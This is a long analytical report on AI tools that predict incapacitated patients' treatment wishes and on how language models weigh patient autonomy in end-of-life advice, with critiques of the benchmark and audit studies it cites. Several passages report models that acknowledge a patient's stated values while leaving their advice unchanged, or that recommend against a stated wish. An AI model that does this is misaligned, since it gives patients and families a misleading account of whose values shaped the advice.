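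This result doesn't rule out the P4. All eight language models are now out of date, and the newest of them gained the most from the examples. The P4 would use fine-tuning, whereas this test put the examples in the prompt. A decision tree is also well suited to kidney choices that differ in three numbers, but it couldn't use an email about a friend's death. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a fluent model must be using a person's past decisions if it has been given them.

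In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues got better results from GPT-4, an even older model. When they gave it a sample of each synthetic cancer patient's choices, its accuracy was about 70%. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that the roughly 70% accuracy came from patients with similar preferences, and ask whether a model can also predict the choices of patients who differ from one another. When patients mostly want the same things, a model can score well by learning the average preference without learning anything about individual patients.

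The result that Earp and colleagues find most encouraging comes from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each about their lives and gave the interviews to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to a long survey of social attitudes. Earp and colleagues suggest that a similar interview about medical values might lead to something like 85% accuracy, far better than most surrogates. But a comparison with surrogates needs the model's raw accuracy, and the study's 85% was measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the model's raw accuracy would be 68%, which is the average for relatives.

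Even an accurate model would help only if surrogates acted on it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), some surrogates said they wouldn't use a predictor because they already knew what the patient wanted. People who feel this way are often wrong, as the Swiss couples were, and they are the people who would have to change their minds for a predictor to help. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and surrogates 68%, and the surrogates adopt its answer in a random quarter of cases. They would then be right 71% of the time, which is only a quarter of the possible improvement.

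### A reason she would not recognise

Suppose a PPP gives a 70% chance that Mrs Lin would refuse the ventilator, and she would in fact refuse. The prediction is based on her being a 78-year-old woman with a certain education and religion, because people like that tend to refuse. She might be insulted to hear it. She would have refused because of her friend's death, or because she hates to be helpless, and the prediction used neither reason. In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this to a puzzle about statistics in court. If 900 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo climbed the fence without paying, each of them is 90% likely to have done so, yet most people think it would be wrong to fine one of them on that figure alone.

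A court can let the spectator go, but Mrs Lin's doctors have no equivalent option. If they refuse to act on the statistic, they are still making a decision about her, because the ventilator stays on.

They could fall back on her best interests, but that standard relies on generalisations too. Funer and Hempeler explain that it depends on what a reasonable person would prefer in her circumstances, so a doctor who applies it has to assume how people in general feel about paralysis or dependence. Someone who rejects survey data in favour of this standard may only be replacing a generalisation that researchers measured with one the doctor assumed.

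Judging Mrs Lin as a person still differs from judging her as a Chinese woman. Developers could leave ethnicity out of a PPP and probably lose little accuracy, because most of the variation in people's wishes lies within ethnic groups. But religion, language and postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so removing it from the data won't necessarily remove its influence.

The philosopher Marco Annoni has a broader objection, which also applies to the P4. He thinks respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than choosing the treatment she prefers, because she must also have taken part in the decision through some act of her own. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but they think knowing what a patient wanted is useful even without knowing why. If Grandpa would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can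 act on that without understanding his reasons.

Both sides could accept that a predictor gives evidence about the patient's wishes but has no authority to consent or refuse on her behalf. Annoni's objection is strong against a hospital that treats a prediction as her decision, but much weaker against a son who looks at a prediction before he makes up his mind.

### What people write when they are not deciding

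A P4 would learn mostly from text written for other purposes, such as a patient's message to a cousin complaining that hospitals are horrible. Funer and Hempeler draw on an old distinction between evidence of what a patient prefers and a choice she has made. The message is at most evidence of her preferences, whereas signing an advance directive is a choice she makes knowing that others will act on it. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a directive above even a very accurate prediction.

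The messages may also be misleading evidence. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, from Bioethics Today, describes a hypothetical patient, Ms P, whose family doesn't believe dialysis would help her. An algorithm recommends it based on her Facebook posts from three years ago. Ms P liked to look happy for her friends, and her family has watched her decline since then. They must now work out what those posts have to do with a situation she didn't foresee.

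Earp and colleagues accept that people present an edited version of themselves online, but reply that people also do this when they plan their care, for instance by playing up their religion or devotion to family when relatives are listening. Some people may be franker online than face to face. A P4 could also use interviews or medical records instead of social media, and patients should be able to say in advance which sources they want used.

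This reply works, but it makes the P4 more like the advance directive it was supposed to replace, because a woman who sits through an interview about her medical values and approves its use has done most of what a directive requires. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore that has gone further in this direction. Its P4 presents scenarios to people who can still answer, shows them which of their values lie behind each suggestion, and points out where their answers conflict. The evidence given for its accuracy is the 86.7% agreement from the early prototype described above, whose users could see its answers and object. A system of this kind might help someone like Mrs Lin a great deal in the year before her stroke, but if her doctors first heard of it the day after, it would have none of her answers to work from.

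### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 can't do its job even if the technology works as intended. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence of the patient's own values.
2. Either the patient left words that bear on the decision or she didn't.
3. If she did, her family and doctors can read those words for themselves, and they don't need a model to paraphrase them.
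4. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training. It then works like a PPP, but looks as if it knows her.
5. So a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful.

The third step is stronger than it may look, because fine-tuning removes most of what a reader would use to judge a remark, such as the date, whom the patient was talking to and whether she was joking. Marchegiani imagines Alice, a woman badly injured in a car crash, who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She defended that view in hundreds of messages. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A model that learns from frequency will probably base its prediction on the hundreds of messages, whereas a person who read the exchange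 with the friend might well reach a different conclusion.

The fourth step would be worse in practice if the P4 imitated the patient's style. Her children might read "please just let me go" in their mother's usual phrasing even though nothing she wrote supported that wish.

Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever in place of the P4. It would convert the doctor's question and each of the patient's messages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It would then find the messages whose lists are closest to the question's and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted into those for and against treatment. The retriever puts privacy at risk because the doctor and the family may read things the patient never meant them to see, and things other people told the patient in confidence.

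Earp and colleagues published their reply to critics a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it doesn't answer her directly, but one of their examples bears on the dilemma. They imagine a P4 that explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. If the email exists, it is far more useful to John's family than the prediction. But a fine-tuned model can't reliably trace its output to a particular message, so someone would have to search John's emails to make sure the model hadn't invented it. A retriever does that kind of search, so the example supports Marchegiani's argument.

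Her second step is the weak one, because evidence about a person comes in degrees. Suppose Mrs Lin never wrote a word about ventilators, but turned down two operations that would have left her dependent, moved her husband out of intensive care early, and complained for years about a sister-in-law who "lingered". None of these settles whether she would want a ventilator, but together they are evidence about her in particular. The kidney study gives some support for this. None of a person's first 20 choices gave the answer to the twenty-first, but a small neural network combined them well enough to predict 82% of the rest correctly. It worked from the person's own choices rather than from demographics. A retriever would leave the family to combine such clues themselves, which people aren't known to do well.

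Group assumptions also affect a retriever's output. Among the messages that suggest Alice would have wanted treatment, Marchegiani's sample output lists "My faith is a big part of who I am." This message isn't about treatment, so it counts in favour only if religious people want more treatment, which is the kind of inference from group to individual that the retriever is supposed to avoid. The sample also counts Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not want life-sustaining treatment, though plenty of donors would disagree. The family could at least see these items and dismiss them, whereas in a P4 the same assumptions would affect the answer without the family seeing them.

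A sensible system would probably show the family what the patient said, with dates, and separately give two predictions of her wishes, one made with her own data and one without it. If the two predictions were nearly the same, the family would know that her data had barely affected the result.

### No answer to check against

Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but they may never find out whether a model correctly predicted an unconscious patient's wishes. If they stop treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her. If they continue and she recovers, she may say she is glad they did, but surviving may have changed her mind.

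Muhammad Ahmad is developing AI surrogates at a Seattle trauma hospital. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports that he can verify his models' predictions only if patients survive and later confirm them. These survivors won't be typical of the patients for whom a hospital would want a prediction, because those who would have refused treatment, and whose doctors stopped it, will mostly be missing. A model that predicted "treat" for everyone could therefore look very accurate when tested only on survivors.

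Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions are no easier to check than a model's. They would test predictors as researchers have tested relatives, by asking people with capacity about imagined illnesses. Where possible, they would also ask people about to lose capacity what they want, and see whether a model using only older data would have predicted it. They would then compare the model's accuracy with that of surrogates rather than expect it to be perfect.

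That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't make models equivalent to relatives. A family can question a daughter about what her mother said and when, and she can admit that she isn't sure. Her mistakes also affect only one patient, while a faulty model may repeat a mistake in every hospital that uses it. Since no single outcome reveals the mistake, it could go on for years. The model therefore needs better testing before use than anyone would ask of a relative.

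The accuracy a P4 needs depends partly on its use. In 2024 Earp and colleagues thought that it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Nikola Biller-Andorno and others replied that a model used to question surrogates or settle disputes between them should demonstrably outperform them. A model that merely equals the average surrogate is a real gain for a patient with no relatives, but it isn't enough for the Lins, who would be using it to determine which of them is wrong.

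### When the remark goes unrecorded

The information a model lacks about a patient can do more harm than the information it has, such as ethnicity, which doctors tend to focus on when they worry about stereotyping.

In an example with invented numbers, 65% of 1,000 women with Mrs Lin's background would want ventilation to continue. Of those who would refuse it, 40% have spoken against machines, compared with 10% of the others.

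| | Would want ventilation | Would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke against machines | 65 | 140 |
| Never did | 585 | 210 |

A model given only a woman's background will estimate a 65% chance that she wants ventilation. If the input also includes that she spoke against machines, she belongs in the first row, where 65 of 205 women (32%) want ventilation. So using the group figure does little harm as long as someone enters the remark.

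If nobody recorded her remark, the model's prediction stays at 65%. It rises to 74% if the model treats the missing record as proof that she never made such a remark, because that puts her in the second row, where 585 of 795 women want ventilation. A woman who told her daughter plainly that she didn't want machines then gets a more confident wrong prediction than a woman whose doctors know only her background.

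Records are also thinner for some patients than for others. An elderly woman may never have written an email, or may have talked about death only in a language her doctor doesn't speak. American cancer patients from minorities have fewer and poorer conversations about their goals, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues noted. Suppose, then, that two groups of 1,000 women have exactly the wishes in the table, but that their hospitals have recorded 80% of the remarks in the first group and 20% in the second. A model that predicts "refuse" only when it has a remark on file gives these results:

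| | 80% of remarks recorded | 20% of remarks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals correctly predicted, out of 350 | 112 | 28 |
| Overall accuracy | 71.0% | 66.5% |

The model applies the same rule to everyone, yet it is four times as likely to identify a refusal in the first group as in the second. It bases its predictions on individual information for many women in the first group, but on what is typical of the group for most women in the second. Overall accuracy differs by less than five points, so a hospital that looked only at that figure could easily miss the disparity. Leaving ethnicity out of the model wouldn't help, since the remarks would still be missing.

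A P4 has the same weakness. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned language model might default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the patient's own data change the model. But that adjustment can't recover wishes the patient mentioned only in unrecorded conversation.

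Mrs Lin's remark is not in any records. If her daughter types it into a predictor, she will get the first row's figure, 32%. Her son never heard the remark, so if he consults the same predictor without it, he will get 65%, and each child will then have a prediction that supports their own view.

Even the 32% depends on what she meant by the remark. If many women who would accept two weeks on a ventilator also say they don't want machines, the remark might be only one and a half times as likely to come from a woman who would refuse as from one who would accept. The chance that she wants ventilation would then be 55%, and the prediction would again match her son's view. Every predictor that uses such a remark needs an estimate of this ratio, and nobody has measured it for women like Mrs Lin.

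### Beyond Switzerland

No predictor appears to have been validated across cultures as of early December 2026. The largest test used people in Switzerland and a single question about resuscitation. Its model learned how age and health relate to wanting resuscitation among people with Swiss hospitals and insurance, though it may work just as well in Seoul.

Research in the wider field is no more advanced. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 67 studies on AI that measures or predicts patients' values. The review found promising technical results but limited validation in real care, and problems with how well the data represented patients. Most of the tools predicted preferences, and few helped patients work out or express their own.

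Developers can adapt a model to a country without showing that it works there. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that language models for China should incorporate knowledge specific to Chinese medicine and healthcare. Such knowledge would probably help a P4 describe the available treatments correctly, but including it would not show whether the P4 can distinguish a patient in Wuhan who wants to die at home from her neighbour who doesn't.

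To show that, researchers would have to present the same scenarios to people in several countries, and to minorities within each, in the language they would use to talk about dying. They would also have to report results separately for each group, including how often the model correctly identified people who disagreed with most of their group. In every group, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of refusing should have refused.

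Measuring the model's accuracy separately for each group takes more participants than any test so far has had. To estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 320 people from each group. A minority that made up 5% of a sample as large as the Swiss one would supply about 90 people, and the estimate for that minority could be off by more than nine points. Researchers then couldn't tell whether the model was more accurate than relatives for that minority or clearly less accurate.

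## The values that language models bring to medical advice

Nobody has built a validated predictor that Mrs Lin's daughter could consult, but she can describe her mother's stroke to a general chatbot and ask what to do. If she leaves out the remark about machines, the answer will depend on the medical facts and on how the model happens to weigh a longer life, comfort and the right to refuse treatment, and nobody set those weights with her mother in mind.

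To judge the answer, she would need to know what the model recommends when no one mentions values, and how much its recommendation changes when someone does. Researchers have begun to measure both, but mostly with older, weaker models and very rarely with dying patients.

### Fifty dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduced VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases in which a doctor could reasonably recommend either of two options. In one, the doctor must decide whether to detain a patient in a psychiatric emergency. Others concern intensive care, palliative care and transplants. A language model drafted candidate cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 candidates, rejected 60 and edited nearly half of the rest.

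Each case in VALUEPRISM includes what the patient or surrogate wants, so the cases show how much weight a model gives a stated wish when it conflicts with another consideration. They don't show what a model recommends when it has no information about the patient.

Twenty-five physicians based in the United States each answered every case once. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered every case ten times, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more, splitting about 18 to 7 on a typical case. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were just as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others.

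This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it compares one model asked ten times with 25 different people. A single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent. Chandak and colleagues also compared the 12 models with one another and found that the models' priorities differed about as much as the physicians' did.

The two-option format may also have made the models look more decisive than they would be at a bedside. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time, but a real family can also ask for an ethics committee or a few more days. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, researchers gave GPT-4o, a much older model, an exam question about a patient with no advance directive. They needed seven attempts to get a majority answer because its answers varied among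 three options. In one attempt it advised counselling the family against aggressive care, and in another it rejected that option as possibly dismissive because the family had not yet reached a consensus. The Lins' situation is closer to this question than to a choice between two treatments, since they have no written directive and no consensus.

### Inferring values from choices

VALUEPRISM uses four standard principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Each option in a case has a score for each principle, which is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.

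Take an invented case in which a patient has refused a ventilator that would probably save her. Continuing ventilation scores +1 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, and stopping scores the reverse. The difference between the options is therefore +2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. Chandak and colleagues assume that these differences determine the choice as follows:

log-odds of choosing the first option = the sum, over the four principles, of weight × difference in scores

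If a model's weight is 0.4 for beneficence and 0.6 for autonomy, the log-odds of continuing are (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 2) = −0.4, so it would recommend continuing about 40% of the time. The researchers work backwards, finding the four weights that best reproduce the model's observed recommendations in all 50 cases.

They then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = exp(weight / 0.262) / the sum of exp(weight / 0.262) over all four principles

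If the other two weights in the example are 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice, autonomy's share is 55% and beneficence's is 25%. Autonomy's weight is 1.5 times beneficence's, but its share is more than twice as large, so differences between principles look larger in shares than in weights.

The results also depend on the scores, which are a matter of judgment. When eight physicians rescored the options, pairs agreed only 59% of the time on average. With the new scores, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same ranking of all four principles. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. So VALUEPRISM gives reasonable evidence about which models have unusual priorities compared with these physicians, but weak evidence about what a particular model values most.

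### How far the models are from the doctors

Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance from the physicians' combined profile that included 95% of individual physicians, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closest to the profile. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, were further away and gave autonomy a share of between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

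Chandak and colleagues correctly conclude that most models fall within the range of the physicians in their study, but that range is wide enough to include a model whose priorities are more unusual than those of nine in ten of the physicians. Four of the 12 models fell outside it, while we would expect fewer than one to do so if the models' priorities were distributed like the physicians'.

A low weight on autonomy differs from a bias towards treatment because it can lead a model to discount a patient's wishes in either direction. Such a model might recommend ventilating a patient who had refused ventilation, or withdrawing a ventilator from a patient who had asked for every available treatment.

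Chandak and colleagues warn that even a model well inside the range could cause trouble if a whole hospital system used it. Suppose that 100 patients face the typical case, in which the physicians split 18 to 7. If each patient sees one of those physicians at random, about 72 will hear one recommendation and 28 the other. If all 100 consult the same model, nearly all will probably hear the same recommendation. This consistency has some value, since a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on who is on duty. But a patient who dislikes her doctor's advice can get a second opinion from another doctor, and asking the same model again will usually not provide one.

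The doctors' range is also American. The panel members were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and the cases were in English. Intensive care doctors in different Asian countries disagree widely about whether to ventilate a patient with severe brain damage, so a model that agreed with the American panel could be an outlier in Seoul or Tehran.

### When the decision-maker changes

A model's apparent values depend on which cases researchers choose. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about rare diseases, and all 11 put justice first. They mostly treated justice as sharing resources equally rather than prioritizing the patient in greatest need. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were somewhat older than those in VALUEPRISM, but the cases probably explain more of the difference in results. Rare-disease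 treatments can cost more than $2 million a dose, and a committee made the decision in about 60% of the cases that named a decision-maker.

The models favoured justice when a committee was deciding, beneficence when clinicians were, and autonomy when the patient was. Zhao and colleagues worry that AI advice could therefore reinforce whichever institution is in charge. The pattern may partly reflect differences between the cases, since committees often exist to divide scarce resources and the cases that mention them may raise more questions of fairness. To find out how much the decision-maker itself matters, researchers would need to change only that detail of each case.

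If the effect is real, the advice in the Lins' case could depend on how the dispute is described. Mrs Lin's son might write that she left the decision to him, while a doctor might write that the case is going to the ethics committee. Both descriptions would be true, and Mrs Lin's wishes would be the same in either case.

### When the patient states a value

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, March 2026) measured how much models change their advice when told what a patient wants. It used two cases based on notes by staff who care for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

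Basu gave four models 13 versions of each case. One version stated no preferences. The other 12 each added a sentence from the patient, with one version for each side of six issues, such as whether quality of life matters more than length of life and whether the patient accepts risk. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

| | Rating with no stated values | Average shift, as a share of the scale | Shifts in the expected direction |
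|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The first column is closest to what this report calls a default. GPT-5.2 was the most aggressive on average, and its rating was one point higher for the heart patient than for the cancer patient, so a single model may have more than one default.

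All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, or 13% to 27%. The paper's text also describes this shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match its own index. Dividing by four twice gives the smaller figures.

It is hard to say whether shifts of 13% to 27% are too small. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, a quarter of the scale, however strongly the patient prefers gentle treatment. Some recommendations also shouldn't change much, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever she thinks about risk. No clinician judged how large each shift should have been. The direction of the shifts is easier to assess, and Gemini 3 Pro did poorly on it. In three of every eight comparisons where Basu had predicted a direction, its rating did not move that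 way.

The ratings are also a weakness, because the models rated their own recommendations. A model could lower its rating without changing the treatment it recommended, or the reverse. The study can't reliably rank the models because it used only two cases and ran each version once. Basu presents it as a pilot, meant partly to provide data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's values.

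Basu's most useful finding for families is that a model's acknowledgment of a patient's values is poor evidence that those values influenced its advice. Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of the heart patient's values. When the model had to list those values before reasoning, its advice shifted slightly less on average. The two most successful methods were making it score every option against the patient's values and making it disclose its own default. Each raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five.

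Chandak and colleagues ran a related check on three models. Fewer than 9% of recommendations changed when they reworded the value-laden sentences in their cases without changing the meaning, compared with 23% when they reversed the meaning. They reasonably take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not merely to wording. But about three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same even after the meaning was reversed. Where the reversed sentence stated the patient's own wish, a model that gave the same recommendation both times must have gone against that wish in one of the two versions.

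Mrs Lin's daughter could test this herself by asking the chatbot for advice in two separate conversations, once with her mother's real remark about machines and once with the opposite remark. If it gives the same advice both times, any sympathetic paragraph it writes about her mother's wishes should not reassure her.

### Advice about marriage, parents and work

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, published in April, Jeripity Venkata (2026) examined whether language models favour the individual over the family. The audit put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata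 compared these scores with national averages from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), followed by India (0.82). For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey average, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to models repeating an outdated stereotype of Japan as traditional and group-minded.

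None of the dilemmas concerned dying. Only one was about a choice of treatment, and in that one the user was the patient and wanted to question a doctor. It is also unclear what individualist advice would be when the user is asking about someone else. A chatbot could put Mrs Lin first by telling her son to follow her wishes whatever the family thinks, or it could put the son first by telling him to make the choice he can live with.

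The comparison with national values also has a serious problem. The audit identifies each survey question by number, but most of those numbers belong to different questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Question number | What the audit says it measures | What the questionnaire asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
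| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The audit may have used the right data and printed the wrong question numbers. But if the printed numbers are right, the two largest gaps, on women's careers (1.85) and arranged marriage (about 1.8), come from comparing marital advice with people's views of universities and authority. Religion is the only topic whose question number matches, and the dilemma about religion and career showed almost no gap (−0.04). Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to the survey topics, but this would not have revealed a mistake in the question numbers. Until someone repeats the analysis, the figure of 0.76 and the ranking of countries are unsafe to rely on.

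The individualism scores depend on the AI judges, not on the survey. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575. The judges knew each user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. They could also share the biases of the models they were judging.

If the judges were roughly right, all three models strongly encouraged personal autonomy, with average scores between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. This seems to conflict with VALUEPRISM, where GPT-5.2, an earlier version of one of the models, gave autonomy very little weight. Models may encourage people to stand up to their families but not to professionals. There is some evidence for this in the audit, where the models were cautious about challenging a manager. The two versions of GPT may also just differ. Either way, a chatbot's advice about marriage is not a reliable guide to whether it will support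 a patient who refuses a ventilator.

### The language of the question and the country named

Other research supports the audit's general suspicion that models lean towards the values of a few rich countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave a standard survey of cultural values to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. When the prompt named no culture, most of the models came closest to the United States. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and found a bias towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *Calibrated to Whom?* (September 2026) compared the default answers of a model called JEV with the answers it gave when asked to play American or Saudi characters. The default was closer to the American characters in 15 of 16 set-ups.

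A user might hope to correct this by writing in another language or saying where she is from. Medical answers do vary with language, although *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether they should. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a friend's depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English than when given the same information in Chinese.

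For values in general, naming a culture usually affects a model's answers more than changing the language does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that explicitly telling models to answer from a particular cultural perspective brought them closer to that country's survey answers than translation did, and that doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English. Luther and Brown tested eight models, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Seven of the eight also moved towards the culture named in the prompt, although they had trouble with Japan and China.

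The individualism audit shows the same pattern for Chinese users. Advice for Mandarin prompts averaged 3.95 when the user didn't mention a country, not far below the 4.23 for American users. When the user added "I am from China", the average fell to 3.50, and it was also 3.50 when the whole prompt was in English. Across all countries, the prompt's language had a small effect that differed by model. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

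If Mrs Lin's son asks his question in Mandarin, he may still get much the same advice as an American would. If he adds that his mother is Chinese, the advice will probably shift towards the model's assumptions about Chinese people in general. Describing what she said and how she lived would give the model better information about her, though it may not use it.

### Consultations that language models write

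These biases can also get into the data used to build medical AI. Recordings of real consultations are scarce because they contain private information, so developers often train systems on conversations written by a language model. The emergency-department voice system, for example, was trained this way.

In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (September 2026), Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues tested how well conversations written by a language model reflect Indian medicine. They had Gemini 3.7 Flash write consultations in Hindi and Telugu, telling it to make the doctor and patient behave in culturally appropriate ways. They also had it write consultations in English for an American clinic. They compared these with recordings of real Telugu consultations and with American conversations written by health professionals.

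| | Real Indian (Telugu) | Synthetic Indian (Telugu) | American, written by professionals | Synthetic American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's words for each word from the patient | 0.79 | 2.59 | 2.06 | 2.67 |
| Doctor's turns that are directive | 58% | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| Patient's turns that agree and ask nothing further | 72% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Doctor's turns with explicit empathy | 3% | 41% | 18% | 32% |

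The real Indian patients talked more than their doctors, often wandered from the question, and usually accepted what the doctor told them. The doctors gave short instructions and interrupted. In the synthetic versions, the doctors did most of the talking and the patients asked more questions, much as in the American conversations. The model seems to have represented Indian culture mainly through vocabulary. Its patients called the doctor "sir" or "doctor" about twice as often as real patients did, and its doctors sometimes called patients "brother" or "son" when those words clearly did not fit the patient's sex or age.

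Shailya and colleagues describe this as a drift towards American patterns, which is only partly right. The synthetic Indian doctors expressed empathy more than twice as often as the doctors in the American scripts, and the synthetic American doctors also expressed it too often. Some of the change is therefore towards a style that language models have in any language, with long explanations and frequent use of "don't worry" and "I understand". The American conversations were also scripts, not recordings, and scriptwriters tend to leave out interruptions and rambling, so real consultations in the two countries may differ less than the table suggests.

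All of these were ordinary outpatient visits, and the drift could matter more when the news is bad. Shailya and colleagues cite a study of how 109 doctors in four countries told people about a leukaemia diagnosis. The American doctors were more likely to tell the patient directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often told the patient in stages or spoke to a relative first. A system trained on synthetic consultations might learn the American approach and use it with a family in Hyderabad, though nobody seems to have tested this.

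### Dying patients and newer models

No study published up to early December 2026 appears to have given models the same end-of-life cases in several languages and compared their recommendations. The closest is probably *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), in which GPT-4o-mini answered moral questions from international surveys in the languages of the countries surveyed. The study grouped a question on whether euthanasia can be justified with questions on abortion, divorce, homosexuality and casual sex. Across this group, the model's answers varied much less between countries than people's did and clustered around typical Western values.

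GPT-4o-mini is long out of date, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a negative gap means the model was stricter or more permissive than the public. The studies of Muslims found that views on euthanasia are a poor guide to views on ventilators, so a model could match a country's opinion on euthanasia and still give bad advice about ventilators.

There is some evidence that models answer questions about dying inconsistently even within one language. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes a case about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia, and the answers differed between prompts. One answer sensibly suggested considering whether she had valued realism over reassurance.

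There seem to be no published results on the clinical values of late-2026 models. *KlinikeBench* (2026), released in September, tested 31 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 333 clinical tasks. It checked whether they reached the right diagnosis, took the right actions and asked the necessary questions, but not how they weighed a patient's wishes. Chandak and colleagues warn that their profiles apply only to the versions they tested. A new version could be better at diagnosis but give less weight to patients' refusals, and the published tests would show only the improvement in diagnosis.

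Advice from language models can influence seriously ill patients about as much as a doctor's can. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, randomly assigned 189 Chinese emergency patients with advanced cancer to read advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek, and measured how much their scores on a scale of care preferences changed. Neither model changed the scores appreciably less than the clinician did, and patients were about equally satisfied with all three. But the trial treated influence as the goal and did not test whether patients made choices that suited them better, so a model that pushed every patient towards the same choice could have done well.

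## Representing many values without one default

A model that steers every family towards the same choice will be wrong about many patients, however good its medical knowledge. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect several defensible sets of values instead of one. Developers can do this in more than one way, and the Lins would get very different advice depending on the developers' choice.

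### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three kinds of pluralism that later studies of health advice have adopted.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will accept. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. For Mrs Lin, such a model might describe three courses: keep her on the ventilator for as long as she lives, continue for two more weeks and then reconsider, or remove it now and keep her comfortable. It would explain which values support each course and leave the choice to her family.

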